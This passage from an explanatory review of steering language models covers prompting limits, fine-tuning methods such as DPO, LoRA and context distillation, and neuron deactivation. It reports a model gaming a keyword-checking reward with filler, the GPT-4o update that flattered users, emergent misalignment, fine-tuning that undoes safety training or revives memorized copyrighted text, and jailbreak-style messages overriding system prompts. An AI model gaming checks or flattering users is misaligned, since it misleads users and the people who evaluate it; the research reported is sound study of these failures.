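| Qwen 27B | 58.8 | 35.0 | 9.4 | 0.6 |

Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, found a much lower limit. The best of 15 models, GPT-5.5, met every constraint more than half the time until the number of constraints reached seven. Claude 4.7 Opus dropped below half at six, and twelve of the models did so at three or fewer. These constraints were harder than Eliav's, though, and included avoiding a common letter throughout and making sentences steadily longer. The number of instructions a model can follow therefore depends on how hard they are. The limit is also rising, since GPT-5.2 dropped below half at two constraints and models newer than GPT-5.5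 can probably manage more than seven.

Some of the decline is simple arithmetic. A model that meets each of ten constraints 95 percent of the time, independently, will meet all ten only about 60 percent of the time. But each constraint also becomes less reliable as others join it. Averaged over Vasileva's models, the chance of meeting any given constraint is about

72% × 0.922<sup>*k*−1</sup>

where *k* is the number of constraints. That gives 72 percent for one constraint and 41 percent for eight. The models met all eight together 5.7 percent of the time. Multiplying 41 percent by itself eight times would give less than 0.1 percent, so presumably a few strong models account for most of the successes.

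Eliav's figures also show that the compounding of each rule's chance of failure doesn't fully explain the drop. Claude Sonnet 5 met all ten rules 93.8 percent of the time. At the same reliability, it should have met all forty about 77 percent of the time, but it did so only 23.8 percent of the time.

*Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) attributes the decline to interference between instructions. Vasileva looked for pairs of constraints that tend to fail together and found an average correlation of only 0.067, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Both findings may hold, because a longer list could make every instruction less reliable without any particular pair clashing. Vasileva also found that compliance with structural constraints, such as an exact number of paragraphs, fell twice as fast as compliance with constraints on words. This is probably because the model has to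 keep track of structural constraints throughout the answer.

There are few easy remedies. In Vasileva's tests, asking the models to plan first made no difference, and letting them correct an answer or make five attempts raised the limit by only one or two constraints. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* reports that rewriting the whole set of instructions once and reusing the new version helps smaller models, while the top models don't need it. Eliav found that lists with headings and bullets had no reliable advantage over plain text. Moving 160 rules from the system prompt to the user's message raised Claude Haiku's compliance by 6.6 percentage points and lowered Gemini Flash's by 8.7, so developers have to test placement on the model they use.

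### Sensitivity to wording

Two prompts that mean the same thing to a person can have different effects on a model. Heyman and Vandeputte found that, from the tenth layer of Llama-3.2-3B on, the activations for five equivalent instructions to flatter the user differed more from one another than the PSR model's activations differed from those for the prompt it was imitating.

Small changes in a prompt's wording can change the output greatly. *When Stability Fails* (2026) describes a test in which models ranked 20 genes from the same data under two similar wordings. The two lists were almost identical for some models and barely overlapped for others. Each wording gave stable results when repeated, so rerunning only one of them would not have revealed the problem.

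IFEval++, a version of IFEval introduced in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025), gives models several variants of each prompt and counts a success only if the model passes them all. Kutomanov reports that scores fell by up to 61.8 percent compared with ordinary IFEval, and by 18.3 percent for GPT-5, the most robust model. These drops probably overstate the effect of wording, because some variants alter the constraint or add a distraction, and passing every variant is harder than passing one. A model that passed each of four variants 95 percent of the time would pass all four only 81 percent of the time if its failures were random and independent.

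Rewording a prompt doesn't always matter. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) compared 262 questions about whom to protect in an emergency with paraphrases that two judges had checked for equivalent meaning. None of the four models tested showed a reliable shift in how often it made each choice overall, though individual answers could still have changed in opposite directions and canceled out. It's safest to try a few wordings on the actual task, especially when a single answer matters more than the average.

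### Drift over long conversations

A system prompt has less influence as a conversation grows. In a 2024 experiment, Li and colleagues had Llama-2-70B, an old model, talk with itself, and it drifted noticeably from its instructions within eight rounds. According to *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), they suggested that the prompt gets a smaller share of the model's attention as other text accumulates.

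Models still drift in newer tests. *SEQUOR* (2026) takes constraints from real conversations and checks whether models keep following them over 50 turns. Kutomanov reports that accuracy fell from the first turn to the last by more than 11 percent with a single constraint and by more than 38 percent with several. *ContextEcho* (2026) examined 23 frontier models in long coding sessions and found that the persona changed substantially in some and hardly at all in others. Compressing the earlier conversation didn't reliably restore the original persona, but inserting an exchange of about 78 tokens did.

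When a model drifts, the old instruction may lose influence while the model's ability to follow new ones survives. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), models played their assigned characters less and less faithfully over a dialogue, but their accuracy on new IFBench instructions mostly didn't change significantly. Repeating the original instruction is therefore a sensible remedy. Kutomanov describes a test with image questions in which restating all the requirements at the end of the input raised compliance by 22.3 percentage points.

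A model sometimes appears to drift because its prompt is missing. Xu and Sheng limited a model to 8,192 tokens of text and had their program delete the oldest tokens when the conversation exceeded that limit. Around turn 36, the program deleted the system prompt, and compliance with the style immediately fell to zero. Repeating the prompt at every turn prevented this but filled the available space by turn 23. A developer can avoid both problems by exempting the system prompt from deletion.

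### Conflict between system and user instructions

Suppose a school's system prompt requires formal explanations and a student asks for slang. Developers generally want the system prompt to take precedence, because otherwise any user could override it. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight (publicly downloadable) models on 41 pairs of incompatible constraints, such as answering in JSON (a structured data format) and answering in plain prose. They put one constraint in the system prompt and the other in the user's message, then swapped them.

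Every model followed either constraint at least 94 percent of the time when it appeared alone. When the two conflicted, the least compliant model, Llama-3.1-8B, obeyed the system prompt in 10 percent of its answers, and the most compliant did so in 96 percent.

A model might follow the system prompt only because it comes first, so the team also tested a control with both constraints in the user's message. Gemma-4-31B followed an instruction 45 percentage points more often when it was in the system prompt than in this control, while Llama-3.1-8B followed it 29 points less often. Gemma-3-27B showed almost no difference, perhaps because its chat format has no separate place for a system prompt and adds the text to the user's message.

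An authoritative tone in the system prompt raised compliance by 27 points in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, but had almost no effect on Llama-3.1-8B. When the user's message was written like a jailbreak, an attempt to get a model to break its rules, the two Llama models followed the system prompt in at most 2 percent of cases.

Llama seems to detect the conflict even when it fails to follow the system prompt. A simple classifier could predict which instruction Llama would follow, with 97 percent accuracy from the model's activations just before it answers and 80 percent from the type of conflict and wording alone. Adding a vector to those activations raised compliance with the system prompt from 13 to 53 percent on four of the conflicts. The study covers only single exchanges and harmless constraints on format, wording and style, so models may behave differently when the system prompt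 contains a safety rule.

### Control over strength

A prompt sets the strength of an instruction with words such as "slightly" or "very," not with a multiplier. Numbers help when the constraint is countable, such as "at most 50 words," but they help much less with formality. In *DIAL* (2026), one comparison method told the model how strongly to follow an instruction on a scale from 0 to 2, but this did not give fine control.

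DIAL's own method begins with the model's token probabilities with and without the instruction. It combines them as

*P*<sub>α</sub>(*v*) ∝ *P*<sub>without</sub>(*v*)<sup>1−α</sup> × *P*<sub>with</sub>(*v*)<sup>α</sup>

where *v* is a possible next token, α is the level of adherence, and ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 1. At α = 0 the instruction has no effect, and at α = 1 it has the effect of an ordinary prompt. Values above 1 exaggerate the difference that the prompt makes. The table applies this to the earlier example, "Plants turn sunlight into," with invented probabilities for the formal prompt.

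| Next token | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| food | 67% | 42% | 20% | 3% |
| chemical | 24% | 47% | 70% | 92% |
| sugar | 9% | 11% | 10% | 5% |

This calculation, known as classifier-free guidance, needs no training, but the model has to run twice for every token. *DIAL* avoids the second run by training a small adapter to imitate the combined probabilities at levels from 0.5 to 2. The model reads only the request, while the adapter receives the instruction and the level. At each token, the adapter computes a direction and a threshold. If the activation falls short of the threshold in that direction, the adapter raises it to the threshold and may then rescale it. Otherwise it leaves the activation unchanged. Because the adapter reads the instruction as text, it can handle new instructions without further training. For Gemma-2-9B, the adapter has 20.6 million parameters,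 and the model runs at 96 to 99 percent of its normal speed in vLLM, a common program for running models.

Raising the adapter's level strengthens its effect fairly smoothly. As the level rose from 0.5 to 2, the average score for expressing a concept rose steadily from 0.20 to 1.42 out of 2. The adapter matched ordinary prompting's score of 1.29 at level 1.5. For personas such as "be humorous," Gemma scored 12.0 out of 100 with no instruction, 76.4 at level 1 and 91.4 at level 2, close to the 92.5 it scored with prompting.

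The adapter is much weaker than prompting at getting a model to follow exact instructions. Alone, it got Gemma-2-9B to satisfy at most 53.8 percent of IFEval prompts, compared with 72.8 percent for ordinary prompting. Using both at level 1 gave 76.9 percent. High levels can also make answers less coherent.

*DIAL* shows that the strength of a written instruction can be adjusted by changing the model's activations, but only someone who can alter the model as it runs can do this. A teacher who uses a chatbot through a website still has to reword the request and try again.

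## How does fine-tuning steer a model, and what else does it change?

A prompt works only while it is part of the model's input. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so a model trained on formal answers can reply formally to "Explain photosynthesis" without being asked for a formal tone. Fine-tuning takes data and computing time. Because the model uses the same weights for everything it writes, training for a formal tone can also change other behavior.

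### Training on sample answers

Supervised fine-tuning, the simplest kind, uses requests paired with good answers. For a formal tone, someone collects requests and formal replies to them. A program then repeats three steps:

1. Run the model on a request and its sample answer, and record the probability it gives to each token of the answer.
2. Calculate how a small change to each weight would affect those probabilities.
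3. Move every weight slightly in the direction that makes the sample answer more likely.

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, write the quantity that training increases as

sum of log *P*(*y*<sub>t</sub> | *x*, *y*<sub><t</sub>) over all tokens of the answer

where *x* is the request, *y*<sub>t</sub> is a token of the answer, and *y*<sub><t</sub> is everything before it.

In the earlier example, the model continued "Plants turn sunlight into" with probabilities of 67 percent for "food," 24 for "chemical" and 9 for "sugar." If the sample answer continues with "chemical energy," training raises the score of "chemical" in proportion to the gap between its probability and 100 percent, and lowers each other word's score in proportion to that word's probability. With a step size of 1, the score of "chemical" rises by 0.76, while "food" falls by 0.67 and "sugar" by 0.09. The new probabilities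 are about 55 percent for "chemical," 36 for "food" and 9 for "sugar." Real training changes the scores indirectly, by adjusting the model's weights, and takes much smaller steps.

Fine-tuning a model to write one sentence more formally changes weights that also help produce sentences about history and cooking, so the model tends to become more formal on those topics too. Developers usually want this, but the shared weights also make side effects hard to avoid.

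### Training on pairs of answers

People often find it easier to pick the more formal of two answers than to write a good one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the standard way to use such choices. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then trains to produce answers that the second model scores highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

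Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train on the pairs directly. Their method, DPO, needs a request, a preferred answer and a rejected one. If *f* is a formal answer and *c* a casual one, training reduces

−log σ( *β* [ log(*P*(*f*) / *P*<sub>0</sub>(*f*)) − log(*P*(*c*) / *P*<sub>0</sub>(*c*)) ] )

where *P*<sub>0</sub> is the probability under the original model, σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and *β* controls how closely the model stays to the original.

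Before training, both ratios are 1, so the bracket is 0, σ gives 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training makes the formal answer four times as likely as before and the casual one a quarter as likely. The bracket is then log 16, or 2.77. With *β* at 0.1, σ gives 0.57 and the loss falls to 0.56. Pairs that the model already separates well have less influence on the next update. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

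The two answers should differ only in the intended way. If the formal answers are also longer, the model may learn to write longer answers.

### Training with a reward

Reinforcement learning doesn't need sample answers. The model writes its own, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. For countable constraints, the scorer can be a short program. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, the paper that introduced IFBench, uses such programs as the reward:

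reward = sum of (weight × check result) over all constraints in the prompt

The training method, GRPO, compares several answers to the same prompt. Suppose the teacher wants three bullet points, at most 100 words and the word "chlorophyll," and the model's four answers meet three, two, two and one of these constraints. The average is two, so training makes the answer that meets three more likely and the answer that meets one less likely. The paper's experiments used 16 answers per prompt.

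Training on these rewards raised an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model from 81.1 to 92.2 percent on IFEval and from 25.5 to 44.6 percent on IFBench, which tests constraints the model was not trained on. In a separate comparison on the same prompts, training on the rewards with GRPO beat DPO by 10 points on IFEval's familiar constraints (89.7 to 79.7) but by only 1.3 points on IFBench (30.6 to 29.3).

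A model can also satisfy the checking program without doing the task. When asked a question about flower prices with several required keywords and a minimum length, one model filled its answer by repeating the keywords. The Tülu model's score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general answer quality, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. To fix this, the paper adds a second reward for good answers. An answer that passes the checks gains 1 point if a general quality model rates it highly and loses 0.5 if not. This brought AlpacaEval back to 31.6, but IFEval fell to 86.1 and IFBench to 30, so the model lost most of its gain on new constraints.

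No short program can check whether a tone is formal, so a reward for tone needs a judge. *VerIF* (2025) combines code checks with a language model that judges properties such as style. The trained model scored 72 percent on CFBench, another test of following constraints, but only 59 percent when trained without the judge.

#### How much data does one constraint need?

To train a model to use a formal tone, supervised training needs formal answers, DPO needs those answers plus a less formal alternative to each, and reinforcement learning needs only requests and a reliable scorer. Xu and Sheng used DPO to train each of eight styles on 10,000 samples written by GPT-4. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) used 12,000 transcripts for the supervised stage of each persona. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* mostly used 60,000 to 100,000 prompts, but these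 covered dozens of constraints at once. A single tone may well need less data than any of these.

### Training a small addition: LoRA

Full fine-tuning changes every weight, which takes a lot of memory. For GPT-3, a 2020 model with 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues report that LoRA cut the memory for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes the original matrix *W* and trains two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, whose product is added to it:

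*W*<sub>new</sub> = *W* + *BA*

If *W* is 4096 by 4096, it contains 16,777,216 numbers, or about 16.8 million. At rank 8, *B* is 4096 by 8 and *A* is 8 by 4096. Together they contain

8 × (4096 + 4096) = 65,536

numbers, which is 1/256 of the full matrix. *B* starts as all zeros, so the model behaves exactly as before until training begins.

At rank 1, *A* is a single row, which multiplies the incoming activations to give one number. *B* is a single column, a direction that the layer adds to its output in proportion to that number. This is close to the PSR model in the last section, with its detector and steering vector, except that the number can be negative. Rank 8 allows eight such pairs of detectors and directions for each adapted weight matrix.

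LoRAs are small enough to make it practical to keep many versions of a model. A LoRA for GPT-3 with rank 4, applied to two of the attention matrices in each layer, takes about 35 megabytes. Storing the model and a hundred of these LoRAs would take about 354 gigabytes, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies.

A small set of added weights can still change a model's behavior a great deal. Maiya and colleagues used LoRA at rank 64 to give three open models 11 personas, including a sarcastic one, a poetic one and one that seems helpful but gives harmful advice.

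### Can fine-tuning capture an author's style?

An author's style is much harder to put into an instruction than formality is. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) compared prompting and fine-tuning for imitating authors' styles. They recruited 28 expert writers, nearly all from leading American graduate writing programs, to imitate 50 well-known authors in passages of up to 450 words. For each passage, a writer received 20 excerpts from the author, a description of the style and a detailed summary of what should happen.

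GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same material as a prompt. For 30 living authors, the team also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the author's complete works. They built the training data backward from the books:

1. Split each book into excerpts of 250 to 650 words.
2. Have GPT-4o describe what happens in each excerpt.
3. Use a request for that content in the author's style as the input, and the real excerpt as the answer.

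The input already gives the content, so what remains for the model to learn is mostly how the author turns it into prose.

The expert writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and machine passages without knowing which was which. No expert judged their own work. The table shows how often both groups chose the machine's passage.

| Readers | Question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned models |
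|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| Experts | Better written | 27% | 58% |
| General readers | Closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers | Better written | 57% | 70% |

The figures for prompted models are converted from the study's odds ratios, which can make preferences look stronger than they are. Experts judging style preferred the fine-tuned models' writing by a little under three to one, but the odds ratio is 8.16 because it divides the odds of choosing the machine (74 to 26) by the odds of choosing the human (26 to 74). *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, a companion paper by Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), decides each comparison by a majority of three experts. By that count, experts preferred the human passage in 82.7 percent of comparisons with prompted models, and the machine's passage in 62 percent of comparisons after fine-tuning.

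The prompted models seem to have kept writing in their default style even with 20 excerpts to imitate. An AI detector flagged 97 percent of their passages and 3 percent of the fine-tuned models' passages. Clichés explained part of the link between a prompted passage being flagged and the experts disliking it, but almost none of that link after fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning used 583 times as many tokens as prompting on average, but fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81 per author. Imitations were not noticeably better for authors with more text to train on.

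The comparison has some weaknesses. The prompted passages came from three models imitating 50 authors, while the fine-tuned ones came from a single model imitating 30. The human competitors were also imitators, so the result doesn't mean that readers prefer a model's imitation of Margaret Atwood to her own writing. All three models are also old, and newer ones may imitate an author much better from a prompt.

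Prompting sometimes controls style better than fine-tuning does. In Xu and Sheng's tests on Llama-3-8B, fine-tuning with DPO produced the intended style in 82 percent of answers, and system prompts did so in 99 percent. The tests used styles that a model can already produce when asked, such as "concise," "poetic" and "French." Training probably helps most when examples show something that an instruction can't easily describe.

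### Training a prompt into the weights

A developer who already has a good system prompt can use it to train the model. In context distillation, a teacher model reads the prompt, and a student model learns to behave the same way without the prompt. The two can start as copies of the same model. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) describes early versions in which Askell and colleagues (2021) trained a fixed set of principles into a model and Choi and colleagues (2022) did the same with personas.

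Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, do it in three steps:

1. The student answers a request without seeing the prompt.
2. The teacher reads the prompt, the request and the student's answer, and computes its own probabilities at each token of that answer.
3. Training adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

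The gap at each token is

sum of *P*<sub>student</sub>(*v*) × log(*P*<sub>student</sub>(*v*) / *P*<sub>teacher</sub>(*v*)) over possible next tokens *v*

In the last section's photosynthesis example, the probabilities of "food," "chemical" and "sugar" were 67, 24 and 9 percent without a formal prompt and 20, 70 and 10 percent with one. The gap between the two distributions is about 0.54, and it would be zero if the student matched the teacher exactly.

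Older versions train the student on the teacher's answers, which gives it no practice at recovering from its own mistakes, so step 1 uses the student's own answers. The table gives accuracy with two system prompts, one for medical questions and one for recognizing unsafe statements.

| Model and task | No prompt | With prompt | Distilled, teacher's answers | Distilled, student's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
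| Llama-3.1-8B, medical | 68.4 | 72.2 | 75.2 | 76.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 59.4 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 76.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, safety | 70.7 | 75.3 | 77.2 | 79.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, safety | 30.7 | 69.5 | 83.3 | 83.1 |

Surprisingly, the students outperformed the prompted model they were imitating. Ye and colleagues point out that, in a similar result on math and games, the student trained on problems the prompted model never saw. Some of the improvement therefore probably comes from practice at the task rather than from a better way of delivering the prompt.

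Maiya and colleagues distilled personality in a similar way. They wrote about ten first-person statements for each persona and put them in the teacher's system prompt, then used DPO to train the student to prefer the teacher's answers over its own ordinary ones. The student then wrote about its own character and held conversations with itself, and was trained on the transcripts. The resulting personas were harder for users to break than those created with system prompts or activation steering, and the models lost little or no performance on common tests of ability.

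A distilled prompt takes up no space in the input, and a long conversation can't push it out of the context window, but changing one sentence of it means training again. *RoDeL* (Yan, Mao et al., 2026) extends the method from prompts to whole documents.

### What else changes

Training a model on a new task can damage its old abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Ostermann and colleagues list forgetting and unintended drift in behavior as main risks of full fine-tuning. The measured losses in the experiments above are mostly small. After instruction training, Tülu's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 68.7 to 66.4, and its score on GSM8K, a test of school math, fell from 84.3 to 83.2. Ye and colleagues distilled lessons about a simple game into Qwen3-1.7B. Its IFEval score fell from 67.3 to 65.1 when it trained on the teacher's answers, but only to 67.1 when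 it trained on its own. The model was already likely to produce its own answers, so learning from them presumably disturbs its other abilities less. But the distillation runs were only 50 steps long, and longer training on a narrow task could do more damage.

Fine-tuning can also bring back behavior that earlier training had suppressed. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) trained GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5-Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into passages in an author's style, much as in the author study. Models trained only on Haruki Murakami's novels reproduced stretches of text, some over 460 words long, from copyrighted books by more than 30 other authors. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o's longest copied stretch was 26 words.

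These books weren't in the fine-tuning data, so the models must have learned them earlier. Training on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, had a similar effect, while training on machine-written stories had very little. In Llama-3.1-405B, chat training had evidently suppressed the copying without removing the memorized text. The original model readily reproduced books, the chat version hardly did, and fine-tuning restored most of the copying.

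The average result, about 49 percent of a book recovered, is less dramatic than it sounds because it pools 100 attempts at every passage and counts any match of at least five words. About three quarters of the recovered text was in runs of fewer than ten words, and under 6 percent was in runs of 50 or more. Even so, a developer who checked only style and writing quality would probably have missed the copying.

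The most worrying side effect is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly on unrelated ones. Liu and colleagues cite Betley and colleagues (2025), who observed this after fine-tuning a model to write insecure code. One possible explanation is that the training examples are equally consistent with a general shift toward harmful behavior and a narrow habit of writing bad code. Liu and colleagues also cite Qi and colleagues (2023), who found that ten adversarial examples were enough to undo a model's safety training and that even harmless data could weaken it.

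These findings mean that testing only the intended behavior isn't enough, because fine-tuning can cause damage in areas the training data didn't cover. They don't show that training for style usually makes a model dangerous. Training on insecure code is very different from training for a formal tone, and the personas trained by Maiya and colleagues kept their general abilities.

### The GPT-4o sycophancy episode

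In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI describes what happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI trains its models on sample answers and then with rewards from several sources. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer, so a reward based on their ratings can encourage flattery. In its account, OpenAI doesn't say how much each change contributed.

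The usual tests didn't catch the problem. Scores on standard evaluations were good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and launched the update.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided that the behavior was unacceptable, and late that night it changed the system prompt. Willison (2025), a software developer who compared leaked copies of the old and new prompts, found that OpenAI had replaced an instruction to match the user's "vibe" with one to be direct and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery." The new prompt was a stopgap for a fault in the model's weights, and OpenAI later confirmed that the old wording hadn't caused the problem.

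According to OpenAI, the new prompt quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday the company began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. The rollback removed the fault, but presumably also any improvements the update had made.

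## How does switching off neurons steer a model?

Switching off neurons means setting their outputs to zero, which has the same effect as deleting a few columns of weights. If some neurons contribute mainly to informal writing, switching them off should make formal words more likely. This requires no training, and it is a narrower change than fine-tuning, which can change every weight in a model. Fine-tuning's side effects are hard to predict partly for that reason.

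Lai, Hangya and Fraser (2024) tried switching off neurons in *Style-Specific Neurons for Steering LLMs in Text Style Transfer*. They believe this was the first work to do so for style transfer, which means rewriting a sentence in another style while keeping its meaning. Newer methods have better reported results than their method, sNeuron-TST, but sNeuron-TST is simple and ran into most of the problems that the newer methods are meant to solve.

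### Finding the neurons for a style

Suppose the goal is to turn informal sentences into formal ones. The method has four steps:

1. Run many informal sentences through the model and record how active each feed-forward neuron is. Do the same with formal sentences.
2. For each style, list the most active neurons. The lists contain between 500 and 10,000 neurons, depending on what works best on a separate set of sentences.
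3. Remove every neuron that appears on both lists.
4. Ask the model to rewrite an informal sentence formally, and set the neurons still on the informal list to zero while it runs.

The model still gets an ordinary prompt in step 4, so the fair comparison is with the same prompt and no switched-off neurons.

Step 3 is necessary because many neurons are active on almost any English text. When Lai and colleagues applied an older selection method to political writing, nearly 95 percent of the neurons it picked for Democratic and Republican text were the same. Switching those off would harm the model's writing in both styles.

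The older method, which did not remove shared neurons, often did worse than the unmodified model. It turned informal sentences into formal ones 74.0 percent of the time, compared with 80.0 percent for the unmodified model. Removing the shared neurons raised this to 79.4 percent, so here it mostly undid damage the older method had caused. Removing them improved results in 11 of the 12 directions tested. The exception was Democratic to Republican, which fell from 40.9 to 37.5 percent despite the large overlap between the two styles' neurons.

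As a check, Lai and colleagues also switched off the neurons for the style they wanted. Accuracy on turning impolite sentences into polite ones fell from 79.5 to 65.5 percent, which suggests that the selected neurons are related to style.

### Repairing the fluency

Switching off neurons made the text less fluent. Lai and colleagues measured fluency with perplexity, which is higher when another model, here GPT-2, assigns the text a lower probability. Lower perplexity usually means more fluent writing. The table shows perplexity before and after switching off neurons, and with the repair described below.

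| Direction | Unmodified | Neurons off | Neurons off, with repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal to formal | 92.5 | 104.2 | 90.8 |
| Formal to informal | 87.7 | 96.8 | 81.5 |
| Impolite to polite | 105.4 | 127.3 | 104.9 |
| Polite to impolite | 92.3 | 105.1 | 83.4 |

Switching off neurons alone raised perplexity by 10 to 21 percent. According to Lai and colleagues, the model starts stringing together words in the target style whether or not they fit.

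Their repair is a form of contrastive decoding, which chooses each token by comparing two sets of probabilities. In this version, both sets come from the same model. The program applies the model's final scoring step to an earlier layer, which gives the probabilities the model would have produced if it had stopped there. It then gives each token *v* a new score:

score(*v*) = log( *P*<sub>last</sub>(*v*) / *P*<sub>earlier</sub>(*v*) )

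Tokens that the last layer considers unlikely are out of the running. Softmax turns the remaining scores back into probabilities.

Suppose the model has written "I" and the next word could be "am" or "apologize." If "am" has a probability of 30 percent at both the earlier layer and the last, its score is log 1, or 0. If "apologize" rises from 10 percent to 40 percent between those layers, its score is log 4, or 1.39. Softmax then gives "am" 20 percent and "apologize" 80 percent.

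An earlier method, DoLa, makes this comparison with layers near the start of the model. Lai and colleagues instead choose from the last few layers, because those contain the most style neurons. At each token, the program picks the layer whose probabilities differ most from the final ones. Shakespearean sentences became modern ones 73.4 percent of the time with the late layers, compared with 65.9 percent with DoLa's layers.

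The formula shows more clearly why contrastive decoding would strengthen a style than why it would repair fluency. Lai and colleagues say it suppresses words that become likely only because neurons were switched off, but in the example above it favors such a word. In their tests, however, perplexity fell below that of the unmodified model.

Contrastive decoding didn't help on its own. The unmodified model scored 47.7 percent at turning toxic sentences into neutral ones. It scored 46.8 percent with contrastive decoding alone, 52.6 percent with only the deactivation of neurons, and 55.4 percent with both.

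### How large are the gains?

The table shows how often LLaMA-3 8B produced the intended style, according to an automatic classifier, before and after the full method.

| Styles | Test sentences | First style to second | Second style to first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal, formal | 500 | 80.0 → 80.8% | 11.2 → 14.4% |
| Toxic, neutral | 2,000 | 47.7 → 55.4% | 29.0 → 32.0% |
| Democratic, Republican | 1,000 | 35.5 → 37.8% | 48.2 → 50.3% |
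| Impolite, polite | 2,000 | 79.5 → 80.6% | 14.8 → 23.3% |
| Shakespearean, modern | 500 | 63.8 → 73.4% | 43.8 → 45.1% |
| Positive, negative | 1,000 | 76.4 → 77.9% | 52.8 → 54.7% |

All twelve scores went up, but only three rose by more than 3.2 points. The gain from informal to formal is four more sentences out of 500, and chance could easily move a score that much. The gains of 7.7 points on toxicity and 9.6 on Shakespeare are too large to attribute to chance. Results on the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-3 were similar, with rises from 48.6 to 57.3 percent and from 64.6 to 74.9 percent.

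The low scores in the last column are partly due to copying. When asked to make a polite sentence impolite, the unmodified model returned it unchanged 34 percent of the time. Copying also distorts the measure of preserved meaning, which compares the original and rewritten sentences for similarity, because a copy gets a perfect score. A good rewrite can score much lower. "I apologize for the inconvenience caused" is a good formal version of "Sorry about that", but the pair scores only 0.447 out of 1.

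Still, some of the lost similarity reflects a real change in meaning. In one of the paper's examples, the method turned "It's hot, open the window" into "Do you mind if I open the window?" The new version is more polite, but the speaker now proposes to open the window instead of asking the listener to do it.

### Neurons for languages

Lai and colleagues took the idea of style neurons from work on languages. Language is in some ways an easier case than style, because a program can reliably tell which language an answer is in.

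One common way to find a language's neurons, from Tang and colleagues (2024), uses entropy, a measure of how evenly something is spread. For each neuron, a program works out the share of tokens in each language on which the neuron is active. It rescales these shares to add up to 1 and calculates

*H* = −sum of *p*(*l*) × log *p*(*l*) over all languages *l*

where *p*(*l*) is the rescaled share for language *l*. Low entropy means that the neuron is active mostly on one language. Here are two invented neurons:

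| Neuron | Active on French | Active on English | Active on German | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% of tokens | 3% | 2% | 0.39 |
| B | 30% of tokens | 30% | 30% | 1.10 |

A neuron counts as a French neuron if it is more active on French than on other languages. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) reports that language neurons cluster in a model's deeper layers and that related languages share more of them.

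In early experiments, changing these neurons could switch a model's output language. But most of those experiments used models that weren't instruction-tuned and prompts that didn't name a language, whereas someone who wants an answer in Japanese would normally ask for one. Xie, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Neuron Intervention Reduce Non-Target Language Output?*, tested whether changing the neurons adds anything when the prompt already names the language. They used four instruction-tuned models, six languages and two tasks, answering questions and summarizing news.

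They picked neurons by how well each one's activity separated the target language from the others, because this worked better than entropy in a small trial. They then set 2,000 of these neurons to their typical value on text in the target language, rather than to zero.

The effect was small and inconsistent. Xie and colleagues reported an average fall in wrong-language answers of only 0.83 percent. The individual changes in their results average about 2.5 percentage points, but most of that comes from one model, Bloomz, on Japanese, where wrong-language answers fell from 72 to 25 percent on questions and from 85 to 46 percent on summaries. Elsewhere the intervention often did nothing or made the problem worse. For example, the share of Llama-2 13B's Chinese summaries in the wrong language rose from 18 to 31 percent.

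One reason is that the intervention usually raised the probability of words in the target language, but not always enough for them to be chosen. If a Japanese word goes from 5 to 30 percent while an English one has 60, a program that always picks the most likely word will still write English. Choosing words at random according to their probabilities would produce some Japanese, though presumably mixed with English.

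The intervention also changed the content of the models' answers. On Japanese questions, it moved 19 percent of Llama-3-8B's answers closer in meaning to the reference answer and 18 percent further away. It also switched 10 percent of the answers to the right language and 6 percent to a wrong one.

Lai and colleagues controlled style better when they left shared neurons out of the set they switched off, but this didn't help Xie and colleagues with languages. They left out the neurons that a target language shared with English and set the remaining English neurons to zero. In most cases, the models then gave more answers in the wrong language. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* instead turned language neurons up for 18 languages and could steer output toward nearly all of them, but performance in other languages generally got worse.

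### Why does switching off a neuron damage other abilities?

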